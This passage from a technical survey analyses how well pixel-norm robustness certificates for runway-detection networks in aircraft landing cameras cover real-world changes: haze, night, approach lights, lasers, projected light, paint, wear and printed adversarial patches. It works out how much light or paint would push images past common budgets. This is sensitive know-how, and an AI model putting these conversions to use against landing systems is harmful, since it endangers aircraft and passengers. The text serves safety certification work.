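A condition that varies in only a few independent quantities is easier to verify, but not necessarily less harmful. The earlier argument that random noise mostly cancels doesn't apply to haze, because haze reduces the contrast between the runway and its surroundings, which the network depends on.

### Measured effects on detectors

The clearest measurement on real flight images compares day with night. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained a standard object detector on 1,000 daytime images from 19 airports, then tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night images from eight other airports. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding runways and drawing accurate boxes around them, fell from 58.60 by day to 15.21 at night.

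Adding flight-simulator images, half of them at night, to the training data raised the detector's night score to as much as 43.75, still far below its daytime score of 67.50. The detector never saw a real night image in training, so the improvement suggests that much of the original drop in score came from the training data and not from missing information in the images. No norm budget discussed so far comes close to covering the change from day to night, when lamps replace paint as the brightest objects on the runway.

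Comparable figures for fog are harder to obtain. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who describe the precision-approach simulator *PASS*, point out that flight tests can't freely introduce or systematically repeat adverse visual conditions. Airbus does have real approach images in varied weather. The dataset behind *Keyline Detection with YOLO* has 6,730 training images from 95 airports, taken by day and night, from 6 km before the threshold to 1 km past it. An average score over such varied images doesn't show the visibility at which a detector starts to fail.

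Taxiing results also depend on the aircraft's starting position. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested a camera-based taxiing network in simulation. From one starting position, the network kept the aircraft on the runway in the morning but steered it off at night. From another, it steered the aircraft off the runway in the morning. Testing from a single position could therefore give the wrong impression of which lighting is harder for the network.

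Most tests with graded fog use synthetic fog and tasks other than those aircraft cameras perform. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) added ten levels of fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground. The average precision of a detector trained on clear images fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. Training on foggy images as well raised the score at every fog level, by up to 0.320 on a scale from 0 to 1, but didn't prevent the collapse in the thickest fog. It also reduced accuracy in clear air by 9.1%.

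*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that cleaning up images before detection helps most when the detector was trained only on clear images, and less when its training included fog.

Fog tests often use arbitrary severity levels, which can hide a failure. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) found that the small vision-language models it tested stayed within 5 percentage points of their normal accuracy at all five levels of a popular fog benchmark. When the study expressed fog as visibility in metres, the models were unaffected down to about 60 m, then failed before visibility had fallen by another factor of ten.

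Even a visibility given in metres needs checking. *Lost in Fog* equates a scattering coefficient of 0.3 with a visibility of about 500 m, and 0.7 with about 100 m. The coefficient is inversely proportional to visibility, so a fivefold fall in visibility should multiply it by five, whatever the unit of distance, but the paper's coefficient only slightly more than doubles.

If a certificate holds only above a stated visibility, the aircraft must also estimate visibility in flight. In *MAVEN*, Khelifi, Johnson and colleagues (2026) estimated visibility with 87.92% accuracy from colour images alone and over 96% when they combined several types of data.

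## Comparing a budget with projected light, lasers and false runway lights

Artificial light can reach a camera by reflecting off the runway or by shining straight into the lens. By day, light projected onto the runway has to be visible against sunlight, so even a small perturbation budget can correspond to a very large amount of projected light. A lamp pointed at the camera needs far less power, and airports already have many such lamps.

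The conversions below assume sunlight of 90,000 lux at the ground and white paint that reflects 90% of it. The lumen is the unit for a source's total output of visible light, and one lux is one lumen per square metre.

### Light on the runway surface

A pixel's value is proportional to the light falling on the surface it shows. If sunlit asphalt has a value of x, an extra E lux raises it by

Δx = x × E / 90,000.

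With x at 0.2, a rise of 8/255 takes about 14,000 lux. Lighting a 10 m by 10 m square to that level takes 1.4 million lumens. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) puts typical indoor projectors at 2,000 to 3,000 lumens, so the square would need about 470 to 700 of them. The most powerful event projectors produce roughly 75,000 lumens, and the square would need 19 of those even if no light were lost on the way.

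These figures are for a change at the sensor. From 3 km away, the 10 m square covers fewer than three camera pixels, and averaging over 76.5 pixels reduces its effect to 0.3 gray levels. To raise a whole network pixel by 8/255, the light would need to cover all the ground in that pixel, a strip about 13.5 m wide and 216 m long, which would take about 41 million lumens.

The smaller budgets are easier to exceed. Reaching the Airbus runway detector's budget of 0.0004 takes a total of about 530,000 lumens at 3 km but only 21,000 at 600 m, because each network pixel covers less ground as the aircraft approaches.

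Extra light spread evenly over the whole scene would multiply every pixel value by the same factor, as in the Boeing study's contrast test. The 5% change in that test corresponds to 4,500 lux. This result doesn't apply to a lit patch, because the patch leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

Changing the image takes much less projected light at night. Suppose existing lights deliver 10 lux to the asphalt and the camera exposes for longer to keep the asphalt's pixel value at 0.2. A rise of 8/255 then takes 1.6 lux, or about 160 lumens over the 10 m square. An indoor projector would add 20 to 30 lux, brightening the asphalt by 100 to 150 gray levels at night but by less than 0.02 gray levels during the day.

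Exposure control wouldn't react to a patch that covers three of the camera's five million pixels, but it could react to a larger one. If a bright patch saturates 1% of a frame that is otherwise at 0.2 of the saturation level, the average rises by 4%. A camera that holds the average constant then darkens the asphalt elsewhere by about two gray levels, which is many times the runway detector's budget.

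### Light aimed at the camera

A lamp's intensity in a given direction is measured in candelas. At a distance of d metres, a lamp of I candelas delivers I/d² lux to the lens, less the light that the air absorbs or scatters. This is Allard's law, which ICAO's *Aerodrome Design Manual* uses to work out how bright runway lights must be.

To convert the result to a pixel value, we can compare the lamp with a sheet of sunlit white paint that fills one pixel:

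Δx = I t / (d² Ω L).

- t is the transmission of the air between the lamp and the camera.
- Ω is the solid angle that one pixel covers, 1/2,120² or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ steradians.
- L is the luminance of the paint, 90,000 × 0.9/π or about 25,800 candelas per square metre.

A lamp of 20,000 candelas, seen from 1,852 m (one nautical mile) with a visibility of 50 km, gives a Δx of 0.91. A pixel covers 0.87 m at that distance, so the lamp fits inside one pixel and adds nearly the brightness of sunlit white paint to it. If the background is at 0.2, the pixel saturates and the change is 0.8, or 204 gray levels. Averaging the image down to 256 × 256 pixels reduces the change to 0.01, or 2.7 gray levels. This is within a budget of 8/255 but 26 times the runway detector's budget of 0.0004.

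A lamp appears brighter as the aircraft approaches, unlike a lit surface that fills the pixel. If the air absorbed and scattered no light, the same lamp would add about 25 gray levels to a camera pixel at 6 km and about 100 at 3 km.

The 20,000 candelas match ICAO's daytime setting for approach lights along the extended centreline, but only when the runway visual range is below 1,500 m. Above that, the setting falls to 10,000 candelas, and once visibility exceeds 5 km the lights normally stay off unless a pilot asks for them. The table applies the formula to these settings at a distance of 1,852 m, with the camera's exposure fixed for a sunny day.

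| Visibility | Intensity | Change in one camera pixel | Change in one network pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km (on request) | 20,000 cd | 204 gray levels | 2.7 gray levels |
| 5 km | 10,000 cd | 43 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 km | 20,000 cd | 6 | 0.1 |

Approach lights come in groups, however. *UFC 3-535-01* (2005), a US military lighting standard, specifies rows of five lights about 1 m apart, with a row every 30 m along the centreline. At 1,852 m, one network pixel covers about 133 m of ground along the centreline, enough for four rows. In 5 km visibility, those 20 lights would raise the pixel by about 11 gray levels. Switching on an airport's approach lights at the official setting can therefore be enough to push the image outside a budget of 8/255.

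Other lights, such as the precision approach path indicator (PAPI), do operate in clear daylight. The PAPI is a row of lamps beside the runway that look red or white depending on the aircraft's height. ICAO's diagram gives 15,000 candelas for the brightest part of the red beam, and the white beam may be 2 to 6.5 times as intense. Each white lamp could therefore saturate a pixel at 1,852 m.

Flashing lights affect a camera differently from a pilot. *UFC 3-535-01* requires the approach flashers to have an effective intensity of 15,000 candelas. Effective intensity describes how bright a flash looks to the eye, which, under the usual formula for very short flashes, responds as if the light were spread over 0.2 seconds. A camera with a 1-millisecond exposure can capture all of a short enough flash, and it then collects about 150 times as much light as it would from a steady 20,000-candela lamp.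 Each flasher fires only twice a second, so most frames would miss the flash.

ICAO calls for dimming approach lights to between 50 and 100 candelas on a clear night. The camera's longer exposure offsets most of that reduction. If the camera records a background of 15 candelas per square metre at 0.2 of full scale, a lamp at the night setting 1,852 m away brings one pixel to between 0.8 and 1.6 times full scale. The 20,000-candela lamp produces about the same pixel value by day.

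### Blur, flare and saturation

A real lens spreads a lamp's light over more than one pixel. Suppose it spreads the light evenly over a block of 3 × 3 pixels. For the 20,000-candela lamp in clear air, the largest change at the sensor falls from 204 gray levels to 26, and the L2 norm from 0.8 to 0.3. But the change in the network pixel rises slightly, from 2.7 to 3.0 gray levels, because no light is lost to saturation.

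Brighter lamps saturate all nine pixels. The maker of the *SunSpot 36-4000 Series*, a landing light for small aircraft, advertises more than 200,000 candelas. At 1,852 m, such a light would raise the network pixel by 24 gray levels with the same blur, compared with 2.7 with a perfect lens. An aircraft waiting near the runway with its landing light pointing up the approach could therefore change the image by more than a budget of 8/255 allows.

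Flare comes from light that scatters or reflects inside the lens. If 1% of the light from the 20,000-candela lamp spread evenly over the frame, each pixel would gain only 2 × 10⁻⁹, a fifth of the Boeing budget. If the lamp stayed at this setting at night, the longer exposure would raise the gain to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is 60 times that budget but still far below one gray level. Real flare is uneven, with halos around the lamp and faint copies of it elsewhere, so some pixels can gain much more than these averages. A lens for a landing camera would need its own measurements.

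Saturation also destroys information, because a pixel at 1.0 has the same value whether the scene behind the glare is paint or asphalt. No later processing of that frame can recover the difference.

### Experiments with road cameras

Published experiments with light have mostly targeted road signs and everyday objects. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues list eight light-based attacks from 2018 to 2022 in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). Five targeted general image classifiers and three targeted sign recognition. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes some of the methods, including projected patterns, laser beams, shadows and reflected light.

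Many of these experiments took place at short range and in weak ambient light. In *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks*, a projector cast patterns onto a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car indoors. In low ambient light, up to 100% of attempts fooled the object detectors. Attacking a full-size car in sunlight would require far more projected light.

*VIPA* (2026) comes closest to using a perturbation budget. It searches for one projected pattern that fools several classifiers from many viewpoints, while keeping the change in the captured image below a set ε. A certificate with the same ε and distance measure would rule out such an attack, provided it held for every viewpoint. However, the starting image already includes plain gray light from the projector, so ε limits only the change the pattern makes and leaves out most of the light the projector adds to the scene.

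The most detailed recent road trials used infrared light, which people can't see but many camera sensors detect. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs from 2 m away. Their camera was usually 4 m from the sign, and the ambient light on the sign averaged 1,000 lux. They tried ten patterns for each kind of error they wanted to cause, such as making the network read a speed limit of 100 as 30.

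Indoors, every pattern succeeded. Outdoors, the success rate was 80% or 90% for speed-limit signs, depending on the intended error, and 70% for a yield sign. When Zimmer and colleagues drove past the signs at 10 or 30 km/h, between 79.8% and 99.4% of the frames produced an error. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so there were far fewer independent trials than frames.

Stronger daylight weakened the attack. In simulations with German signs, the attack made a speed limit sign look like the lowest limit 96% of the time at 10 lux, 92% at 2,000 lux and 41% at 4,000 lux. Full sun is more than 20 times brighter than 4,000 lux.

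The conversions in lux and candelas don't work for infrared, because both units measure only visible light. An infrared lamp can produce close to zero lux and still saturate a pixel, so the conversion has to start from the lamp's power and the sensor's sensitivity at that wavelength. An infrared-blocking filter would remove most of the effect, but Zimmer and colleagues report that many car makers leave it out because it reduces performance in low light. Makers of landing cameras that have to work at night could face the same choice.

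Two flashlight studies also show the influence of daylight. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch whose effect depends on a flashlight shining on it. The attack succeeded about half the time on three cameras, and more often at around 8 pm than at 2 pm. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares printed patches with a flashlight aimed at the camera as ways to make a car's mapping system misread the shape of the road. Both methods could make a road appear straight in two cloudy scenes, but only the flashlight worked in two night scenes, because glare and blur hid more of the picture while the patches became almost invisible. Four scenes are too few for a reliable success rate, but the difference agrees with the calculations above.

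Lasers can put a bright spot on a sign or shine directly into a lens. Zimmer and colleagues note that earlier infrared-laser attacks on signs could cause errors, but the attacker couldn't choose which wrong sign the network reported. They also consider it hard to keep a beam on the camera of a moving vehicle.

Some experiments exploit a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another, so a light that flickers quickly brightens only some rows and leaves stripes. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) is an early study of this weakness. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies it to road signs, where the effect depends on the camera's timing and the sign's position in the image. A camera with a global shutter, such as the FLIR camera used to check the reference values, exposes all its rows at once and doesn't show these stripes.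 On a rolling-shutter camera, a resize that averages eight rows into one, like the reference camera's, would blur stripes much narrower than eight rows into a general brightening.

More recent infrared work, such as *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), still concentrates on traffic signs.

### From a road sign to a runway

The success rates from road trials can't be applied to a landing aircraft, because almost every condition differs.

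| | Road trials by Zimmer and colleagues | Approach with the reference camera |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 to 9 m, or from 30 m when driving | 6,000 to 280 m |
| Speed | Up to 30 km/h | About 250 km/h |
| Ambient light | About 1,000 lux | Up to 90,000 lux by day |
| Viewing angle | 10° to 27° from face-on | About 3° above the surface |
| Network's task | Detect or name a sign | Locate the runway |

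Size is the main obstacle for projected patterns. Zimmer and colleagues found that their network could not recognise signs smaller than 18 × 18 pixels. To cover that many pixels on the reference camera, a pattern on a runway 3 km away would have to be about 25 m wide and 490 m long. It would also have to work over a large range of distances, since the runway's apparent width grows about 21-fold as the aircraft approaches from 6,000 m to 280 m.

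Even at 250 km/h, an aircraft takes about 82 seconds to cover that part of the approach, far longer than a car takes to pass a sign. A steady light on the ground would therefore appear in many frames, and a position filter that averages out brief errors might not remove a persistent one.

A lamp pointed at the camera does not have to be large to affect the image, even from kilometres away, as approach lights show. But saturating a few pixels is much easier than shifting the detected positions of all four runway corners consistently. The road experiments provide little evidence about whether light can do the latter, because most of them only tested whether an attack could change a label or hide an object.

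No published trial seems to have tested projected light, infrared light or lasers on a landing network. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) identifies attacks as a challenge for runway detectors, but it is about training rather than physical light. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, extends the concern to the downward-facing cameras that drones use to track their movement over the ground. Those cameras have a different task from runway detection and usually work much closer to the surface.

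### Laser strikes and misleading lights

Pilots in the United States reported 10,994 laser strikes on aircraft in 2025, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). That was 14% fewer than in 2024 but well above the 7,398 recorded in 2016. Pilots have reported 337 injuries since the FAA began counting in 2010.

These figures describe effects on people, and the number of laser strikes can't be converted into a rate of camera failures. The FAA warns that a laser can fill the flight deck with light and cause flash blindness that can outlast the beam. An undamaged camera can recover within a frame or two, once its exposure control has settled, although a strong beam can permanently damage a sensor. A beam that enters the cockpit may also miss a camera mounted elsewhere on the aircraft, and the pilot would have nothing to report if a beam hit only the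 camera.

Ordinary ground lights can mislead pilots too. *Regulatory Article 3515*, a British military rule, restricts dangerous or confusing lights near runways. For some instrument runways, the protected area extends at least 3,000 m beyond each end and 750 m to either side of the extended centreline. The reference camera's field of view is about 3.5 km wide at 3 km, so it would also pick up many lights outside that area.

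In July 2017, an Air Canada crew cleared to land at San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. No one had tried to deceive them. The runway next to theirs was closed and unlit, and they mistook the taxiway for their own runway. They broke off the landing after descending to about 18 m above the ground.

The incident shows how lighting can mislead a human crew, but not whether a landing network would make the same mistake. A pixel budget wouldn't determine that either, because the network could mistake the taxiway for the runway even in an unperturbed image.

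## Comparing a budget with painted markings and printed patches

Paint needs no power, and its contrast with the asphalt stays the same in bright or dim daylight. It usually changes few pixels, but it can change each by most of the range from black to white. Comparing paint with a budget requires calculating how many pixels a marking covers, which depends on its size, its distance from the camera and the shallow angle of the approach.

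### The size of a marking in the image

For a camera with a focal length of f pixels, a marking of width w and length ℓ at range R has an image size of

width = fw/R, height = fℓ sin(3°)/R.

The factor sin(3°), or 0.052, accounts for foreshortening. It is correct near the point the aircraft is descending towards, but markings short of that point appear somewhat taller.

Suppose yellow paint raises the brightness of a 10 m by 10 m square of asphalt by 0.5, to 0.7. At 1,852 m, the square is about 11 camera pixels wide and 0.6 pixels high. It fills 60% of each pixel it crosses, so it raises each one's value by 0.30.

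| Distance | Image | Size in pixels | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,852 m | Camera | 11 × 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 1,852 m | Averaged to 256 × 256 | 1.2 × 0.07 | 0.037 | 0.04 |
| 300 m | Camera | 71 × 3.7 | 0.50 | 8.1 |
| 300 m | Averaged to 256 × 256 | 7.4 × 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

These figures ignore the air, which at a visibility of 50 km would take about a tenth off the changes at 1,852 m.

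At the averaged network input, the distant square is within both of the usual L2 budgets (36/255 and 0.5), but it is not always within the L-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The square is slightly wider than a network pixel, so it may fill one pixel's width or straddle two, and the largest pixel change varies from about 0.02 to 0.037. That change exceeds the L-infinity budget in roughly half of the possible alignments, so moving the aircraft a few metres sideways can change whether the square is within it.

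None of the three budgets contains the square at 300 m. The square can exceed 8/255 once the aircraft is within about 2.2 km, 36/255 within about 810 m and 0.5 within about 350 m. A certificate with a fixed ε therefore covers the square only on the farther part of the approach. In a full-resolution crop, the square is outside all three budgets at both distances.

Shot noise has an L2 norm of 16 at the sensor, and even the nearer square has only about half that. After averaging, the square has the larger norm, at 0.63 compared with 0.21 for the noise. A large painted square would therefore use less of an L2 budget measured at the sensor than the noise in an ordinary photograph would.

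### How much paint each budget allows

One network pixel of the reference camera covers a strip of ground 1.35 m wide and 21.6 m long at 300 m, an area of 29 m². At 1,852 m, it covers about 1,115 m². If all the new paint falls inside one network pixel, that pixel changes by 0.5 times the fraction of its area that the paint covers. Paint spread over several pixels changes each of them less, so the table gives the smallest painted area that can reach each budget.

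| Budget at the network input | At 300 m | At 1,852 m |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 10⁻⁸ (Boeing key-point network) | 0.6 mm² | 22 mm² |
| L-infinity 0.0004 (Airbus runway detector) | 230 cm² | 0.9 m² |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 1.8 m² | 70 m² |
| L2 36/255 | 8.3 m² | 315 m² |
| L2 0.5 | 29 m² | 1,115 m² |

The first two rows apply those networks' budgets to the reference camera rather than the cameras in the original studies. At 300 m, a patch smaller than half a sheet of A4 paper can exceed the runway detector's budget, and a fleck of paint can exceed the key-point network's. For a full-resolution crop, all of these areas would be 76.5 times smaller.

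### Wear, rubber, snow and closure crosses

Markings also change without any attacker. Paint fades, tyres leave rubber where aircraft touch down, snow covers the markings, and airports paint large crosses on closed runways. The table gives an illustrative example of each at 1,852 m, after averaging to 256 × 256 pixels. The examples use twelve threshold stripes, each 1.8 m wide and 30 m long, and a yellow cross made of two diagonal bars, each 20 m long and 3 m wide.

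| Change | Largest change | L2 | Customary budgets that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stripes fade from 1.0 to 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.10 | Both L2 budgets |
| Rubber darkens 15 m × 300 m of asphalt from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | L2 0.5 |
| New closure cross | 0.028 | 0.03 | All three |
| Snow covers the runway, raising asphalt from 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.70 | Over 3 | None |

The closure cross matters most to the pilot but has the smallest norms. It stays within 8/255 until the aircraft is about 1,600 m away, so a certificate for that budget would guarantee that the network keeps reporting the runway as before. This is correct if the network only has to locate the runway, but another part of the system must then recognise that the runway is closed. A network meant to recognise closures should instead change its output when the cross appears. White paint would make the cross more visible, with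 a change of 0.044, which exceeds 8/255.

The norms also don't measure whether the changed pixels matter to the network. Half of the Boeing network's key points are on touchdown markings, in the part of the runway where rubber builds up. Darkening those markings could affect the network far more than an equal change to bare asphalt. Snow can hide the markings completely, and if it also covers the grass, it hides the edges of the runway too. There seem to be no published measurements of how worn paint, rubber or closure crosses affect a runway network's accuracy.

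### What limits a painted pattern

An attacker could try to choose a pattern that confuses the network more than ordinary paint would. Most research on such patterns, usually called adversarial patches, starts with digital images and only sometimes continues to printed ones. Printing gives an attacker less freedom than a digital image does. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this loss in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than the requested ones.

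They then compared two decals designed to stop networks from recognising vehicles in simulated aerial images. One was designed with these measured colours and the other with an idealised set, while all 17 other recorded settings stayed the same. The measured colours made the decal more effective against three of six conventional segmentation networks, which label every pixel in an image, but less effective against two of four object detectors and against a network that takes a text description of what to find. Limiting an attacker to printable colours is therefore not a reliable defence.

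On the monochrome reference camera, colour matters even less, because only brightness reaches the network. Black and white paint already cover most of the brightness range. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a stop sign caused the intended error in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, a stop sign faces the camera at close range, unlike a runway marking.

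Distance removes fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues describe this by counting how many cells of the pattern fit inside one image pixel. If a 10 m square on the runway contained 256 × 256 cells, each camera pixel at 300 m would average together about 3.6 cells across the runway and 69 along it. At 1,852 m, the whole square would affect only two to six pixels in the network's input, so even an elaborate pattern would produce much the same input as a plain gray rectangle.

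Evidence from aerial images only partly supports this limit. When Shrestha and colleagues applied all their constraints to a 1.2 m decal, the number of adjustable values fell from 196,608 to 378, and the success rate against one segmentation network fell from 0.042 to 0.001. But in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) smoothed one pattern until it was almost a single colour, and it still reduced a detector's confidence by 47%, compared with 21% for a random pattern of the same size. Losing detail weakens a pattern, but a large area of the right colour may still have an effect.

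Viewing angle is a further obstacle. The success rate of Shrestha and colleagues' 2 m decal against the same segmentation network fell from 0.289 when the camera was within 10° of directly overhead to zero when it was more than 60° from overhead. A camera on a 3° approach is 87° from overhead, beyond the 70° limit of their tests. The decal's effect on their four detectors showed no clear trend with angle, but it was very small at every angle.

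A painted pattern, like a projected one, would have to keep working as its apparent size changes. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* lists this change as a challenge for runway detectors too. When the camera was nearly overhead, Shrestha and colleagues' success rate fell from 0.691 at altitudes of 19 to 30 m to 0.036 at 50 to 63 m. Distance changes much more during a landing approach.

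Requiring a pattern to work in many images also weakens it. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each image, without the printing constraints, the segmentation network missed 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. With one pattern for all images, it missed 6.5%. A pattern on a runway would need to work in many frames of an approach but on only one runway, so designing one is probably harder than the first case and easier than the second.

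### Trials with printed patches

Early work on hiding objects from aerial detectors was entirely digital. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) added patches to images of parked aircraft. Fairly small adversarial patches could hide a whole aircraft. Patches of random noise had much less effect, which showed that the adversarial patches did more than cover part of the aircraft. The study left tests with real patches to future work.

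In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first such tests. They put printed patches on car roofs and long strips on the ground around the cars, then filmed them from a building at a height of 40 m and from a drone at 60 m. The detector's average confidence score for the cars fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the lighting and the type of patch. The strips worked better than the roof patches in digital tests but worse in physical ones.

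Woo and Lee found the same result in simulation, where strips around the car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a roof patch. Their paper also presents results from printed patches, but it credits the table to Du and colleagues and the values are identical, so the two papers provide only one set of physical measurements. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips worked less well in practice because small positioning errors changed their alignment with the car. That explanation wouldn't apply to painted runway markings, because the paint can't move relative to the runway.

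Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed from nearly overhead. As in the marking formula, an object's size in the image depends on its real size divided by its distance, so a small model at close range can stand in for a full-size vehicle farther away. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. In the 21 pairs that matched the range of altitudes in their simulation, the decal never hid the vehicle.

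Shrestha and colleagues had no successes in 21 trials with printed decals, and calculated with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most 0.133. The simulated rate was 0.121, so the test doesn't show that printed decals work worse than simulated ones. If the true rate were 0.121, there would be about a 7% chance of no successes in 21 independent trials. The trials weren't fully independent, because they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise the limit to about 0.35. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors. They also cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a gap between simulated and printed patches, but Woo and Lee's physical data come from Du and colleagues.

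Their controls are more useful for future runway tests. For every decal, they also tested an ordinary design of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of putting any object on the vehicle. Against the four detectors, the adversarial decals succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases and the ordinary ones in 1.1% to 4.9%. Depending on the detector, the ordinary design accounted for between about a third and nine tenths of the success rate. A runway test would also need a plain marking of equal area and brightness. Otherwise, researchers might blame an adversarial pattern for an error that any new paint would cause.

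All these trials involved vehicles or aircraft viewed from above or nearly above, at distances of tens of metres. Lane-keeping research comes closer to the geometry of an approach, because a car's forward-facing camera also views the road at a shallow angle, but the car is much nearer to the surface than a landing aircraft. No published trial seems to have tested a painted or printed pattern on a runway using a camera view from an approach. A 1:100 scale model viewed from 18.5 m could reproduce the image geometry of a real runway at 1,852 m, but not the haze along the path, the aircraft's motion or the way full-size paint reflects light.

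### Why painted area works better than a norm

The L-infinity norm of painted markings hardly depends on their size. At the sensor, white paint that fills one pixel of asphalt and white paint that covers the whole runway both have an L-infinity norm of 0.8. A ball large enough to contain either would also allow every pixel in the image to change by 0.8, which few networks could tolerate.

The L2 norm grows with both the area of a marking and its contrast. Once a marking is large enough to fill whole pixels, its L2 norm depends on its area multiplied by the square of its brightness change, so painting 100 m² with a change of 0.5 gives the same L2 norm as painting 25 m² with a change of 1.0. A painted marking can also have the same L2 norm as a faint change to the whole image. For example, the 10 m square at 300 m has the same L2 norm at the sensor as a shift of 0.9 gray levels in all five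 million pixels.

Research on patches usually describes the change differently. In Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, norm budgets appear as a way to keep digital noise invisible, but the formula for a patch uses a mask M:

x′ = (1 − M)x + Mp.

The mask is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern p replaces the original image x only inside the patch. The formula limits where the image may change but not how strongly. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds that cameras can barely capture invisible noise and that larger patches have a stronger effect. Visible area is therefore a better measure than ε of what an attacker can control.

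The simplest budget of this kind is the number of pixels that may change, by any amount. Counting every pixel that the 10 m square touches, even partly, gives these ranges:

| Distance | Camera pixels touched | Network pixels touched |
|---|---|---|
| 1,852 m | 12 to 26 | 2 to 6 |
| 300 m | 284 to 360 | 8 to 18 |

The pixel count rises as the aircraft approaches, but the painted area stays at 100 m². An area in square metres can therefore describe the same paint throughout the approach, and the marking formula converts it to pixels for each distance. The paint's location must also be specified, because when the aircraft is 1,852 m from the square, an identical square 2,000 m farther along the runway would cover only about a ninth as many pixels.

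A pixel count alone is still too broad, because it allows changes to isolated pixels anywhere in the image, whereas a painted marking covers a connected region of the ground. Limiting the change to one rectangle makes the set of allowed changes much smaller. A rectangle of 9 × 2 pixels, enough to cover the 10 m square at 300 m, has 63,240 possible positions in a 256 × 256 image, and few of them are on the runway. A verifier could check each position in turn, letting the pixels inside the rectangle take any value from black to white.

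The neighbourhood test by Kouvaros and colleagues came close to this form, but it allowed changes of only 2.55 gray levels. Shrestha and colleagues mention certified defences designed for patches of limited size but didn't test any. Such a proof would cover worn stripes, closure crosses and adversarial patterns if they fit inside the rectangle, but not haze or sensor noise, which change nearly every pixel.

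## Writing a robustness claim in physical units

Haze can be measured by visibility in kilometres, and paint by area in square metres. Neither measure converts to a single ε that holds for a whole approach, so a robustness claim for a landing camera has to name the physical changes it covers. Researchers disagree about what role norm budgets should still play in such a claim.

### The dispute over norm budgets

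Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers rarely need to keep their changes small. They identified well over fifty papers on defences that use the same rules: the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change and found none. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, can crop the picture openly, because their viewers only want to see the fight. In the popular example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars, knocking the sign over is easier and always works. The cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them down.

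For a landing camera, this argument is convincing for attacks that use light or paint. Nobody on board compares the image with an unaltered original, so an attacker has no reason to stop at 8 gray levels. The equivalent of the fallen stop sign is a runway hidden by snow. A landing system has to recognise that runway as unusable, whatever ε its network tolerates. But many image changes involve no attacker. Sensor noise, for example, is always present, and in bright light it fits within an L2 budget of 0.5 after averaging.

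Small budgets are meant to represent changes that people can't see, but Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) show in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that an image can look much the same after a change with a large norm and different after a change with a small one. Slightly rotating or shifting two 32 × 32 photographs left them looking much the same, but it changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each, with a largest change of at least 0.87 of full scale. To test small changes, they asked 399 people online to name the contents of images, and showed the originals and the altered versions to separate groups. When alterations designed to mislead people changed about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits, people named the digits correctly only 3% of the time.

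The first result applies directly to a landing camera, where turning the nose by 0.027° takes the image far outside a small L-infinity ball. The second needs restating because a landing system must respond to changes in the correct output, whether or not a person would notice them. A new closure cross on the runway can change each pixel by at most 8/255 and still change the correct decision. When the camera turns, the correct positions of the runway corners in the image also move, so it would be wrong to claim that the output stays the same. The claim should instead limit the error relative to the true positions.

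Mangal and colleagues accept that a norm ball leaves out changes such as rotation, but they argue that nobody can write a general formula for whether two images mean the same thing. Using a second network to check this doesn't help, because an attacker could fool both. They also call norm robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. A rotated image may lie outside the ball, but its angle lies in an interval, and verifiers can bound the angle much as they bound a pixel. They also cite evidence that improving norm robustness can improve other kinds.

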